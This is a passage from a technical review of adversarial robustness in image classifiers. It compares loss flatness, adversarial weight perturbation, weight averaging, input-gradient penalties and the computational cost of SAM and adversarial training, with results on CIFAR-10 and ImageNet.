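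The two studies' results may well differ because they measured flatness on different images. Stutz and colleagues mainly used test images, on which an overfitted network does badly, while Kim and colleagues used training images, which such a network fits closely. When Stutz and colleagues also tried training images, flatness still predicted robustness, but less clearly.

The choice of attack probably matters less. Kim and colleagues found a nearly linear relationship between the gaps from ten-step PGD and those from AutoAttack across 30 RobustBench models, with two exceptions. They estimated that running AutoAttack on their own networks would have taken at least a year on six GPUs.

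### Adversarial training can sharpen the loss

In 2020, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues reported in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that adversarial training led to sharper minima, although one might expect flatter ones if robust networks tend to be flatter. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and estimated the 20 largest Hessian eigenvalues of each network's training loss. The eigenvalues grew with the budget, even when adjusted for the overall scale of the loss.

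The best attack depends on the model's weights and can change abruptly when they do. For example, suppose a model has one weight w, an input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + e^(wx)), and the attacker can change x by up to ε. If w is positive, the attacker raises x to 1 + ε, and if w is negative, the attacker lowers it to 1 − ε. As w increases through 0, the best attack switches, and the slope of the loss with respect to w jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2.

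With ε = 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8. With ε = 1.2, it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the lowest loss is at the kink, where the model's output does not depend on its input. Increasing the budget ε therefore sharpens the kink, and a large enough budget puts the minimum there.

Liu and colleagues checked this explanation in real networks by moving the weights a short way in opposite directions and comparing the resulting attacks. The two attacks on each image were almost the same when the weights moved along a random direction, but much less alike along the direction of greatest curvature, where the error rate under attack also rose sharply.

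In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for a linear classifier. Training it against ℓ2 attacks sharpens its loss as a function of the weights, and larger attacks sharpen the loss more.

These results are compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues, who measured every network on the robust loss at 8/255. Liu and colleagues measured each network on the loss at its own training budget, so they compared different loss surfaces. An undefended network's loss can be flat on ordinary images but steep under attack. The Hessian eigenvalue also depends on how the weights are scaled, and it did not track robustness in Stutz and colleagues' comparison. Entropy-SGD was more robust than the baseline but had a larger eigenvalue (5,773 against 1,990).

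### Flatness in distributed adversarial training

In *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, Cao, Yuan and Sayed asked whether flatter models are always more robust when several computers train together. In centralised training, all the computers update one shared model. In decentralised training, each computer keeps its own model and data and repeatedly averages its weights with those of its neighbours. They tested two decentralised methods, diffusion and consensus. In diffusion, each computer takes a gradient step and then averages. In consensus, it averages first and then applies a gradient computed at its weights from before the averaging.

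Their theory compares how quickly centralised and decentralised training leave a sharp minimum. In centralised training, only gradient noise pushes the model out, and this noise shrinks as batches grow. In decentralised training, differences between the computers' data also push it out, and this effect remains with large batches. Decentralised training should therefore leave sharp minima sooner and settle in flatter ones. The proof requires large batches and a small attack budget.

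Cao and colleagues tested the prediction with 16 simulated computers, each using batches of 128 images. They measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, ε = 3/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, ε = 3/255 (%) | Clean accuracy, ε = 8/255 (%) | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 84.60 | 59.55 | 71.44 | 35.86 |
| Consensus | 90.73 | 69.18 | 82.74 | 43.05 |
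| Diffusion | 90.89 | 68.52 | 84.38 | 38.71 |

At 3/255, both decentralised methods produced flatter, more accurate and more robust networks than centralised training. At 8/255, the diffusion network was noticeably sharper than the centralised one but still almost three points more robust. Cao and colleagues judged flatness from plots of the robust loss along random directions, which they rescaled to match the size of each filter's weights, so the comparison does not depend on a raw Hessian eigenvalue.

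They attribute the result at 8/255 to optimisation. Centralised training used an effective batch of 2,048 images and ended with a much higher training error, and a poorly trained network can be flat and still perform badly. Flatness may therefore help only among networks that have reached a similarly low loss. Even at 3/255, the decentralised networks were about six points more accurate on ordinary images, so flatness may not account for their extra robustness.

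### Why correlation cannot show that flatness causes robustness

A third factor can change flatness and robustness together. During robust overfitting, longer training makes the network fit its training images more closely, and both its sharpness and its robust test loss rise. The two would be correlated during training even if neither affected the other. Weight decay, data augmentation and extra data limit overfitting and may affect robustness in ways unrelated to the shape of the minimum.

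The way Stutz and colleagues measured robustness may also explain some of the correlation they found. Suppose a two-class network, given an attacked image, scores the wrong class 3 points higher than the right one, which gives a loss of about 3.05. A weight change that widens this gap by 10% raises the loss by 0.29. If all the scores were twice as large, the loss would be about 6.00, and the same relative change would raise it by 0.60. The network would make the same decisions, but its robust loss and measured sharpness would both roughly double.

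Label smoothing, which trains the network to make less confident predictions, fits this pattern. It nearly halved the average rise, from 1.21 to 0.65, but improved robust accuracy by only 1.6 points. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that when the robust loss is above about 2.3, the loss from random guessing among ten classes, lowering it mostly reduces confidence in wrong answers and has little effect on accuracy.

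Causation could also run the other way, since a method that makes a network robust might flatten its loss as a side effect. Telling these possibilities apart requires experiments that deliberately change flatness during adversarial training and compare networks that were trained on the same data, fit the training images about equally well and were stopped at equally good points.

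## Experiments that add flatness to adversarial training or flatten the loss around inputs

Methods that seek flat minima can be used with adversarial training or instead of it. Perturbing or averaging a network's weights while it trains on attacked images flattens its robust loss. Because this changes flatness deliberately, it tests whether flatness makes networks robust more directly than a correlation can. Other methods flatten the loss around each image without targeting the shape of the minimum.

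### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually improves or levels off as training continues, so it is common to train for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this is a bad idea in adversarial training. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 and then fell to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They found the same decline, called robust overfitting, on all four datasets they tried:

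| Dataset and budget | Best robust test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the decline smoother but also lowered the peak. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted.

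Early stopping works well. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point for a PreActResNet-18, which then reached 53.1% accuracy under attack. The usual remedies for overfitting, used without early stopping, did worse than this. Cutout, which hides a patch of each image, gave 51.2%, mixup, which blends pairs of images, gave 50.9%, and penalties on large weights gave 47.0% at best. Only adding unlabelled images to early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone (59.8%).

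Early stopping also eliminated the apparent advantage of TRADES. Under the same attack, basic adversarial training with early stopping scored 57.7%, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. Any new method therefore needs to beat an early-stopped baseline.

Flatness was a natural remedy to try, because researchers already associated flat minima with less overfitting in ordinary training. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a PreActResNet-18 for 200 epochs and plotted its robust loss along random directions in the weights. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103. Until then the loss surface was flat and the robust generalisation gap was small, but afterwards the surface sharpened as the gap grew. By the end, robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images.

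Early stopping gave the flattest loss surface of the methods Wu and colleagues compared, but not the most robust network. The early-stopped network had a robust accuracy of only about 60% on its training images, which limited its robust accuracy on new ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that flatness helps only if the network also learns to resist attacks on its training images, and they looked for a way to keep training without the loss becoming sharp.

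### Adversarial weight perturbation

Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), adds a second attacker to adversarial training:

min over w of max over v of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w + v; x + δ, y) ]

where ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l. As in SAM, all the images in a batch share the weight change v. One update runs as follows:

1. Craft the adversarial inputs by running ten-step PGD on each image against the current weights.
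2. Compute the gradient gₗ of the average loss on these inputs for each layer, and move the layer uphill by vₗ = γ‖wₗ‖gₗ/‖gₗ‖.
3. Compute a new gradient at the perturbed weights w + v, on the same adversarial inputs.
4. Restore the original weights and take an ordinary step with the new gradient: w ← w − η∇L(w + v).

With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 moves by 0.1. The limit is proportional to the length of the layer's weights, so it adjusts when the layer is rescaled. The last three steps are SAM's update applied to attacked images, except that the radius is set separately for each layer.

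Wu and colleagues compared AWP with basic adversarial training on PreActResNet-18, using ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255, ℓ2 budgets of 128/255 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| Dataset and norm | Training | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | Basic | 85.57 | 52.79 | 44.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | AWP | 82.00 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
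| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | Basic | 89.57 | 69.15 | 65.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | AWP | 90.18 | 72.69 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | Basic | 56.33 | 27.22 | 20.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | AWP | 54.19 | 30.71 | 30.28 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | Basic | 92.18 | 53.36 | 44.49 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | AWP | 93.85 | 59.12 | 55.87 |

AWP nearly eliminates robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it led basic training by 10.3 points at the end of training, but by only 2.6 points when each network's best checkpoint was used. Early stopping alone could therefore have produced about three-quarters of the final gain. The other 2.6 points are a real improvement, since cutout, mixup and weight penalties left the best checkpoint between 51.6% and 52.9%.

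AWP also improved several stronger methods. These results are for WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Clean, without AWP (%) | Clean, with AWP (%) | AutoAttack, without AWP (%) | AutoAttack, with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic adversarial training | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 |
| Pre-training | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 |
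| Extra unlabelled images (RST) | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

The gain from AWP was smallest with extra training images, perhaps because they already limit overfitting. AWP also helped against SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's outputs, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also compared AWP with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ training budget of 8/255, AWP raised robust accuracy from 79.5% to 80.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%. With an ℓ2 training budget of 128/255, it raised robust accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. The robust figures for adversarial training match the AutoAttack results at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, a mild test that may understate AWP's benefit at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

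Zhang and colleagues suspect that clean accuracy falls because perturbing inputs and weights together makes the task too hard. But AWP raised the clean accuracy of the WideResNet trained with TRADES, so perturbing both does not always lower it.

### How much of the gain comes from flatness

AWP's effect depends on the size of the weight perturbation, γ. Wu and colleagues found clear gains for γ between 0.001 and 0.005, though they give γ as 0.01 in one place and 0.005 in another for the same 55.39% result. At 0.02, the loss surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Using five or ten steps instead of one to find the weight perturbation made almost no difference.

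The direction of the perturbation matters even more. Random weight changes had to be as large as the layers' weights (γ = 1) to flatten the loss about as much as AWP did with γ = 0.005. Changes that large made the network hard to train, and its robust test accuracy fell, so a flat robust loss is not enough to make a network robust.

These experiments come closer than the correlational studies to showing that flatness causes robustness, because AWP changes flatness deliberately while the training data stay the same. But AWP also changes how closely the network fits its attacked training images and leaves smaller weights in the deeper layers, so flatness may not account for all of the 2.6 points.

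The theoretical case for AWP is weaker. Wu and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected robust error when Gaussian noise is added to the weights. They replace the average rise in loss under that noise, which appears in the bound, with the worst-case rise that AWP reduces. The bound also contains a term of about 4√(1/(2αn)), where n is the number of training images and α is the noise per weight divided by the length of the whole weight vector.

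For a network with a million weights, typical noise stays within AWP's radius at γ = 0.005 only if α is about 0.000005 or less. With 50,000 training images, the extra term is then at least 5.7. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at this setting.

### Averaging the weights during adversarial training

Weight averaging is a simpler way to flatten the robust loss. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, kept an exponential moving average of the weights during adversarial training:

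w_avg ← τ · w_avg + (1 − τ) · w

Training continues from the current weights w, and only the evaluation uses the averaged weights w_avg. The experiments used WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 from the strongest parts of AutoAttack and from another attack, MultiTargeted. Without averaging, ten early-stopped networks had a mean robust accuracy of 50.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Averaging added 1.41 points, slightly more than the 1.11 points from switching to TRADES. With extra unlabelled images, the baseline was 58.4% and averaging added 0.73 points.

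Averaging also makes it less important exactly when training stops, because the averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs. Gowal and colleagues then combined averaging with TRADES, a much larger network and the smooth SiLU activation function. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack reached 57.2% without extra data and 65.9% with it, compared with previous records of 53.7% and 59.5%. Much of that improvement comes from changes other than averaging.

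Averaging weights doesn't stop robust overfitting. In the combined recipe, a set of weights loses half its influence on the average after about 140,000 images, or roughly three passes through CIFAR-10, so weights from an overfitted stage of training soon dominate the average. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports robust overfitting in averaged networks after the learning rate drops.

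*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that averaging still helps when extra data have removed robust overfitting. It suggests that, besides flatness, the benefit may come from the average behaving like an ensemble of networks from different points in training. An ensemble can be more accurate than its members even if flatness has no effect.

Later methods choose more carefully which weights to average. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) reweights points along the training path and reports 48.96% accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, against 47.94% with a moving average. In one-step adversarial training, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) found that a plain average also suffers catastrophic overfitting, because nearly all the weights from late in training have already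 collapsed. It therefore varies the decay rate with the quality of the adversarial examples. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) automatically selects which iterations to include in the average.

Weight averaging and early stopping are still in use. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training at 8/255, chooses checkpoints by their robust accuracy on 1,000 held-out images and also evaluates averaged weights. The averaged networks performed no better than chance until their batch-normalisation statistics were recomputed on 4,096 training images. One study cannot show how common these techniques are or how many current recipes use AWP.

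### Limiting the steepest slope near each image

The methods above flatten the loss with respect to the weights. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization*, flatten it with respect to the input. For an image x, they find the steepest slope anywhere within the attacker's budget:

S(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖∇ₓL(w; x′, y)‖₁

The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute slopes for all the input values, since an ℓ∞ attacker can move every value at once. On a straight path from x to any attacked image x′, the loss never rises faster than S(x) allows, so

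L(x′) ≤ L(x) + ε · S(x)

If an image has a loss of 0.1 and S(x) is 10, an attack at 8/255 can raise the loss to at most 0.41. This is below 0.69, so the network still predicts the correct class. Unlike the bounds based on flat minima, this one doesn't require converting weight changes to image changes.

Local flatness regularisation minimises the average of L(x) + λS(x) over the training images, where L(x) is the loss at image x and S(x) is the size of the largest gradient near x. For each image, it uses an attack such as PGD to search for the nearby point x′ with the largest gradient, then updates the weights to lower both the loss at x and the gradient at x′. The search may miss the steepest point, so the trained network has no guarantee of robustness.

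Xu and colleagues tested their defence on a small MNIST network at a budget of 0.3. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 96.8% with their defence, 95.4% with adversarial training and 2.0% with standard training. Clean accuracy was about 99.5% for both defences. However, MNIST is an easy dataset. All four attacks in the study also follow gradients, which the defence is designed to make small, so AutoAttack would be a better test.

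The method has a close mathematical link to adversarial training. If the loss is nearly linear, an FGSM step raises it by about ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁. Training on FGSM examples is therefore approximately the same as minimising

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

This is also the local flatness objective with λ = ε and the search confined to the original image. The approximation gets worse as ε grows, even for a simple model. For example, a two-class linear model with weights (3, 1) and a score of 2 in favour of the correct class has a loss of 0.127 and an input gradient with ℓ1 norm 0.477. With ε = 0.01, FGSM raises the loss by 0.00485, and the formula predicts 0.00477. With ε = 0.1, FGSM raises it by 0.057, and the formula predicts 0.048.

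### Penalising input gradients on ImageNet

Earlier attempts to penalise only the gradient at the original image had not been competitive on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, made the idea work on ImageNet. They minimised

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 allows for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Training used no attacked images. The table shows AutoAttack results for a Swin transformer, alongside a network trained on three-step PGD examples at 4/255 with what was then the best recipe for ImageNet:

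| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ε = 1/255 (%) | ε = 2/255 (%) | ε = 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. It also lowered clean accuracy almost as much, so training only on ordinary images doesn't avoid the trade-off. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result, since AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and accuracy under PGD fell towards zero as the allowed perturbation grew.

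The results depended heavily on the activation function. With the penalty, a ResNet-50 that used ReLU reached only 16.9% accuracy on clean images and 6.8% under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised these to 60.3% and 30.0%, close to the 59.3% and 32.6% from adversarial training. The same change improved the robust accuracy of adversarial training by only one point. ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so a small gradient at the original image may not stay small a short distance away. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, which may help explain the earlier failures.

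This method is close to adversarial training, although it never creates adversarial examples. Dividing its objective by 0.8 gives the loss plus 1.5(ε/σ) times the gradient norm. Under the FGSM approximation, this is one-step adversarial training with a budget of 6/255.

Properties of the gradient other than its size also affect robustness. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues encouraged the gradients of the class scores to line up with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. Clean accuracy was 76.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 35.0%, well below the other defences but far above the standard network's zero.

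### ATENT

Jagatap and colleagues took the averaging idea behind Entropy-SGD and applied it to images. Their method, ATENT (adversarial training with entropy), minimises the average loss over altered images x′ near each training image x. An altered image counts in proportion to

exp( L(w; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖² )

Entropy-SGD gives more weight to nearby settings with low loss, whereas ATENT gives more weight to nearby images with high loss, because those are the ones an attacker would choose. The parameter γ again controls the size of the neighbourhood. ATENT finds suitable images with noisy gradient steps:

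x′ ← x′ + η′[∇ₓL(w; x′, y) + γ(x − x′)] + a little Gaussian noise

The first term in the brackets raises the loss and the second pulls the image back towards the original. Without the noise, this is gradient ascent on the loss with a penalty for distance instead of PGD's fixed limit. Jagatap and colleagues describe ATENT as a noisy version of PGD training. For ℓ∞ attacks, they replaced the second term with clipping, because the gradient of the ℓ∞ distance affects only one input value at a time and training failed to converge.

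On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained with ATENT had 85.7% clean accuracy and 57.23% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. MART did slightly better than ATENT. Jagatap and colleagues list early-stopped adversarial training at 56.8%, but ATENT's lead over it is doubtful, because 56.8% matches the figure that Rice and colleagues obtained with their own, slightly stronger version of PGD. Under the 20-step attack used to evaluate TRADES, their network scored 57.7%, higher than ATENT's. ATENT also suffers from robust overfitting, and its 57.23% comes from the peak just after the learning rate dropped.

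### Where the loss has to be flat

Entropy-SGD applies much the same idea to the weights as ATENT applies to the inputs. On MNIST, where Entropy-SGD was hardly more robust than SGD, Jagatap and colleagues measured 96.4% accuracy for ATENT under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 77.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 2. ATENT also trains on altered images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. However, it is hard to flatten the loss around an image without using information about how the loss changes there.

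To resist an attack, a model must keep its loss low throughout the budget around each new image. A small slope at the image is enough only if the slope changes little between there and the edge of the budget. This may be why the gradient penalty came within half a point of adversarial training at a budget of 1/255 but fell 4.5 points behind at 4/255.

Flatness in the weights is more useful when the training loss already includes an attack. SAM and AWP perturb the weights in similar ways, but SAM flattens the loss on ordinary images and AWP flattens it on attacked ones. Models trained with AWP were far more robust than those trained with SAM in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but nearly all of the difference comes from AWP's adversarial training.

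AWP and weight averaging are additions to adversarial training, and ATENT is a variant of it. Local flatness regularisation also searches around every image at each update, but for the steepest slope instead of the highest loss. Of these methods, only the gradient penalty needs no such search, but to first order its objective is the same as that of training on FGSM examples.

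## Training cost compared

Zhang and colleagues call SAM a "lightweight substitute" for adversarial training and point out that the ten-step PGD training in their experiments takes ten times more computation than standard training. SAM takes only twice as much computation as standard training, so the description is fair when SAM is compared with ten-step PGD. But adversarial training can use fewer steps, and some versions take no more computation than SAM.

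### Gradient computations per update

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, which gives the loss, and a backward pass, which gives the gradient. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, note that a gradient with respect to the image takes about as much computation as one with respect to the weights. PGD training with K steps therefore takes K + 1 gradient computations per update, K for the attack and one for the weights.

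With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 updates and 100 epochs take 39,100.

| Method | Gradients per update | Gradients in 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 39,100 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 1 | 39,100 |
| SAM | 2 | 78,200 |
| One-step adversarial training | 2 | 78,200 |
| Input-gradient penalty | about 2.5 | about 97,800 |
| Ten-step PGD training | 11 | 430,100 |
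| Ten-step PGD training with AWP | 12 | 469,200 |

Measured in passes per batch, the gradient penalty takes 2.5 times as much work as standard training, because Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed five passes instead of two. AWP adds one gradient computation per batch to the adversarial training it accompanies, which is 9% more work with a ten-step attack.

Weight averaging adds even less training time. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD for 100 epochs in 6,954 seconds without averaging and 7,027 seconds with it, an increase of 1%. Averaging raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.3% to 50.5% but lowered clean accuracy by three points.

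### Measured times

The counts are a rough guide to running time. In *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, Gupta, Dube and Verma timed standard and ten-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, each for 155 epochs on two V100 GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues timed seven-step training at about four days on a single Titan X. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed single batches of ImageNet on eight V100s.

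| Measurement | Standard training | Adversarial training | Ratio by count | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50, ten steps | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 11 | 6.2 |
| Gupta and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10, ten steps | 2.2 hours | 14.7 hours | 11 | 6.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, WideResNet-32-10, seven steps | 780 minutes | 5,418 minutes | 8 | 6.9 |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, Swin transformer, three steps | 0.749 seconds | 2.943 seconds | 4 | 3.9 |

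Gupta and colleagues don't explain why their ratios are so far below 11, but two causes are likely. An attack step needs only the gradient for the image, so software can skip the gradients for the weights, which make up roughly a third of the work. Ten-step training would then take about 7.7 times as much computation as standard training. Loading images and updating weights also take the same time per batch under either method, which lowers the ratio further. The large transformer spends nearly all its training time on forward and backward passes, and its measured ratio matches the one calculated by counting passes.

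Training times from different papers are not comparable. SAM and one-step adversarial training both need two gradients per update, and three papers timed one or the other on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. Chen and Zhou report 2.35 hours for 200 epochs of SAM, or about 1.2 hours per 100 epochs. Pan and Yao's one-step training took 0.55 hours per 100 epochs on an unnamed GPU. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 10 seconds per epoch for the same one-step code on an A100, or 0.28 hours per 100 epochs. Hardware and settings can evidently make a fourfold difference between methods that need the same number of gradients per update.

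Training time depends as much on the number of epochs as on how long each one takes. Stopping Wu and colleagues' 200-epoch run at its peak would have halved the training time and produced a better network. Gupta and colleagues save time early in training. They found that the finished network responds to adversarial examples from the early epochs much as it does to ordinary images, so they begin with standard training and switch to adversarial examples once the loss levels off. This cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5 with similar or better accuracy, provided the switch came before the learning rate dropped.

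Memory use is rarely a reason to choose between SAM and PGD training, because attack steps run one after another and can reuse the same space. It can matter for some faster methods. On Tiny ImageNet, Pan and Yao measured peak memory use of 4.6 GB for plain one-step training and 18.6 GB for FGSM-PGI, a variant that starts each attack from gradient information gathered earlier in training.

### Cheaper versions of SAM

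Half of SAM's computation goes into finding the weight perturbation, and most efficient variants reduce that half. Some skip the perturbation on many updates. SS-SAM chooses between SAM and SGD at random, averaging 1.5 gradients per update if the odds are even, and AE-SAM uses SAM only where the loss looks sharp. LookSAM recomputes the perturbation periodically and reuses it in between. Momentum-SAM, as Wang and colleagues describe it, perturbs the weights along the optimiser's momentum, a running average of past gradients that is already in memory. *ZO-SAM* (2026) replaces one of the two backward passes with an estimate based on loss values.

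*EMASAM*, from 2026, needs one gradient per update. It starts from a moving average of the weights, moves a distance ρ towards the current weights and computes the gradient there. The reasoning is that the average is stable, so moving away from it leads to a less stable position. A ResNet-18 trained this way reached 96.23% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.09% for SAM and 94.57% for SGD. But a plain moving average of the weights reached 96.04%, so most of the gain over SGD may come from the averaging rather than the perturbation.

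Other variants do the same work in less time by using more hardware. *SAMPa* (2024) rearranges SAM so that two GPUs can compute its two gradients at once, with communication between them taking 7.5% of the running time. *Asynchronous Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Fast and Accurate Deep Learning* (Jo, Yun and colleagues, 2025) builds each perturbation from the previous update's gradient, which a slower processor can compute in the background on a smaller batch. For example, a CPU that takes eight times as long per image as the GPU gets 16 images for every 128 the GPU gets. The resulting network matched SAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 (92.66% against 92.53%) at close to SGD's speed. This is a little surprising, since *SAMPa* reports that SAM can do worse than the ordinary optimiser when its two gradients come from different batches.

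Computational savings are often smaller in practice than in theory. *SAMPa* found that ESAM, the variant by Du and colleagues, was no faster than SAM when it selected a subset of examples, and LookSAM's accuracy was almost three points below SAM's. In *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), a method that activates only 47.7% of a language model's weights on average reduced training time by 14.9%.

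Zhang and colleagues add that the fastest SAM variants are quicker than one-step adversarial training. Judged by the number of gradient computations, this is correct for variants that need only one per update. But of the variants that reduce SAM's computation, they measured the robustness of only ESAM.

### "Free" adversarial training

Adversarial training can also get down to one gradient per update. A single backward pass can produce the gradients for the weights and for the image together, and ordinary PGD training throws one of them away each time. Shafahi and colleagues use both:

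1. Run the network on a batch with the current perturbation δ added to the images.
2. In one backward pass, compute the gradients for the weights and for the images.
3. Update the weights with the first, and move δ by ε times the sign of the second, clipping it to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch m times, then keep δ as the starting perturbation for the next batch.

"Adversarial Training for Free!" describes a method that trains on each minibatch m times in a row and divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. With m = 8, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, five minutes more than standard training. The resulting network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for a network trained with seven-step PGD. With m = 2, clean accuracy rose to 91.5%, but accuracy under the same attack fell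 to 33.9%.

Gupta and colleagues object that finding a good m may take several runs, which reduces the saving. In Pan and Yao's experiments, free training took as long as one-step training, probably because it ran for more updates. It matched the accuracy of unaveraged PGD training under AutoAttack (44.3%), but its clean accuracy was ten points lower.

### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

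One-step training can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the one-step attack it trains on. Starting each attack from a random point within the budget helps, but only at smaller budgets. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a WideResNet trained this way had 57.2% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 6/255, but 0% at 8/255.

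The same paper, from 2025, traces the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few input values. FGSM moves every value by the full budget, however little each one matters. Suppose an image has four values and the gradient is (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). FGSM moves all four equally, in a direction about 50° away from the gradient. The proposed remedy moves each value by an amount that depends on its gradient g:

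δ = ε · sign(g) · (|g| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

With q = 1 this is FGSM, and with q = 2 it is a step along the gradient itself. With q = 1.2, the three smaller values move 63% as far as the largest, and the angle falls to about 38°. The method sets q separately for each image, raising it when the gradient is more concentrated.

Under Pan and Yao's protocol, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the results were:

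| Training | Time relative to plain one-step | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step (FGSM) | 1.00 | 69.2 | 37.3 |
| Adaptive step | 1.02 | 82.2 | 46.8 |
| Adaptive step, noisy start and consistency term | 1.42 | 78.2 | 49.6 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 3.52 | 82.4 | 50.5 |

The consistency term penalises differences between the network's scores for the noisy image and the attacked image. Plain one-step training scores well above zero here because the protocol keeps the checkpoint that does best against PGD on held-out images. When FGSM replaced the adaptive step in the third recipe, one run in three collapsed, and its robust accuracy on held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37.

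The explanation is less certain than the results, because raising q also weakens the training attack, and that alone might prevent the collapse. On CIFAR-100, training with the adaptive step still collapsed late when it used the setting chosen for CIFAR-10, and the run was usable only because a checkpoint had been saved before the collapse.

### SAM and one-step training at equal cost

Catastrophic overfitting is mainly a danger at large budgets, whereas SAM offers protection only at small ones. At 2/255, one-step training is stable, and it costs the same two gradients per update as SAM:

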